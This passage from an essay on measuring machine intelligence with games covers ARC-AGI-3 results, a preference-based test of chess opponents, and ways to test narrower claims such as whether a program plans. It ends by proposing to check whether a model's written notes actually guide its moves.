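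Togelius and colleagues' prediction of almost certain failure no longer holds for unfamiliar puzzle games, but their proposed test is still much harder. Popular video games can require fast reactions, many hours of play, or common sense about people and objects. ARC Prize notes that its own games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, and it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent. Developers can also practise on ARC-AGI-3's public games, so its unpublished ones test whether a model can learn new games in a familiar format. Running the current models on Ying and colleagues' 100 games would show how far the improvement extends.

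Even with these limits, success in new games is much better evidence of general intelligence than any number of wins at chess. It shows that the system can learn, which was one of the abilities French wanted to examine.

### Whom people prefer to play

In Kulikov's Preferential Engagement Test, unlike in a Turing test, the judge knows from the start which player is the machine. The judge spends time with both players and then chooses which one to continue with. The machine passes if the judge chooses it.

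The two tests can give opposite results. A chess program might play so much like a person that nobody could tell it was a program, but lose its appeal once people found out. Conversely, someone might prefer an hour with Wikipedia to an hour with a rude and boring person. Kulikov's evidence that chess programs fail the preference test is that 20 randomly chosen active Lichess players had played an average of 3,662 games against people and 41 against computers.

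Kulikov argues that people play two games at once, one on the board and one against the opponent's psychology. In a world championship match, Kasparov offered a knight for a pawn and Karpov declined it. When an interviewer later asked whether Karpov had trusted Kasparov's calculations or his feelings, Kasparov said his feelings. Amateurs have psychological habits too. Kulikov once moved a queen next to a threatened king because being close felt like protection, and this allowed checkmate in one move. An opponent can look for such habits in a person, but has no reason to expect them in an ordinary engine.

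The Lichess figures only weakly support this explanation, because the site makes it easy to find a human opponent, and people may want to improve their ranking or simply enjoy company. Kulikov rejects the idea that computers are too strong, because players can lower the computer's level. But a weakened engine makes strange mistakes, which could also put people off.

Programs such as Maia allow a better test because they reproduce many human habits. If people miss the psychological game, they should prefer Maia to an engine weakened to the same strength, even when they know both are programs. Researchers could also tell half the players that Maia is a person. If those players chose to continue playing more often than players who knew the truth, the difference would come from belief alone, because both groups would face the same program.

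The Preferential Engagement Test therefore measures how much people value an opponent when they know what it is. This is useful to a company designing a chess partner, but it is little evidence of whether the partner has a mind. Kulikov suggests that the test might provide more evidence under radical enactivism, a philosophical view that treats basic thinking as skilled interaction that needs no inner representations. On that view, a machine that people consistently preferred would have shown some of the relevant skills. Kulikov admits that this conclusion takes a couple of leaps of faith. Engagement is also possible without a skilled partner, since people can become absorbed in a crossword.

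### Testing a claim about a machine's mind

Evaluators can make progress by replacing the question of whether a machine thinks with a narrower, falsifiable claim, such as "this program plans." If the claim is true, the program should do better with more time or memory, keep to a plan when nothing has changed, and have internal values that contain information about later moves. An imitation program could keep to a plan by copying people who do, but it would be much less likely to meet all three predictions without planning in some sense.

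To test whether a program understands the game, researchers need positions where a general rule and a collection of learned examples would lead to different moves. The altered rings of stones that still beat KataGo after its extra training are one example. Ordinary games contain few such positions, so researchers have to look for them deliberately.

The strongest tests change something inside the system and predict the effect. Dziwniel and Lu came close to this when they gave their chess program a false clock reading and its rate of blunders fell. The notes that GPT-6 Astra keeps during ARC-AGI-3 could be tested in a similar way. ARC Prize found that the model records objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, including an instruction to extend one mechanism and then retract another. A model could write sensible notes and choose its moves in some other way, so notes that look like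 deliberate reasoning about how the game works may not guide its play. To find out, a researcher could replace one correct rule in the notes with a false one and hide the evidence against the false rule. If the model then made the moves that would be right under the false rule, its notes would be guiding its play.
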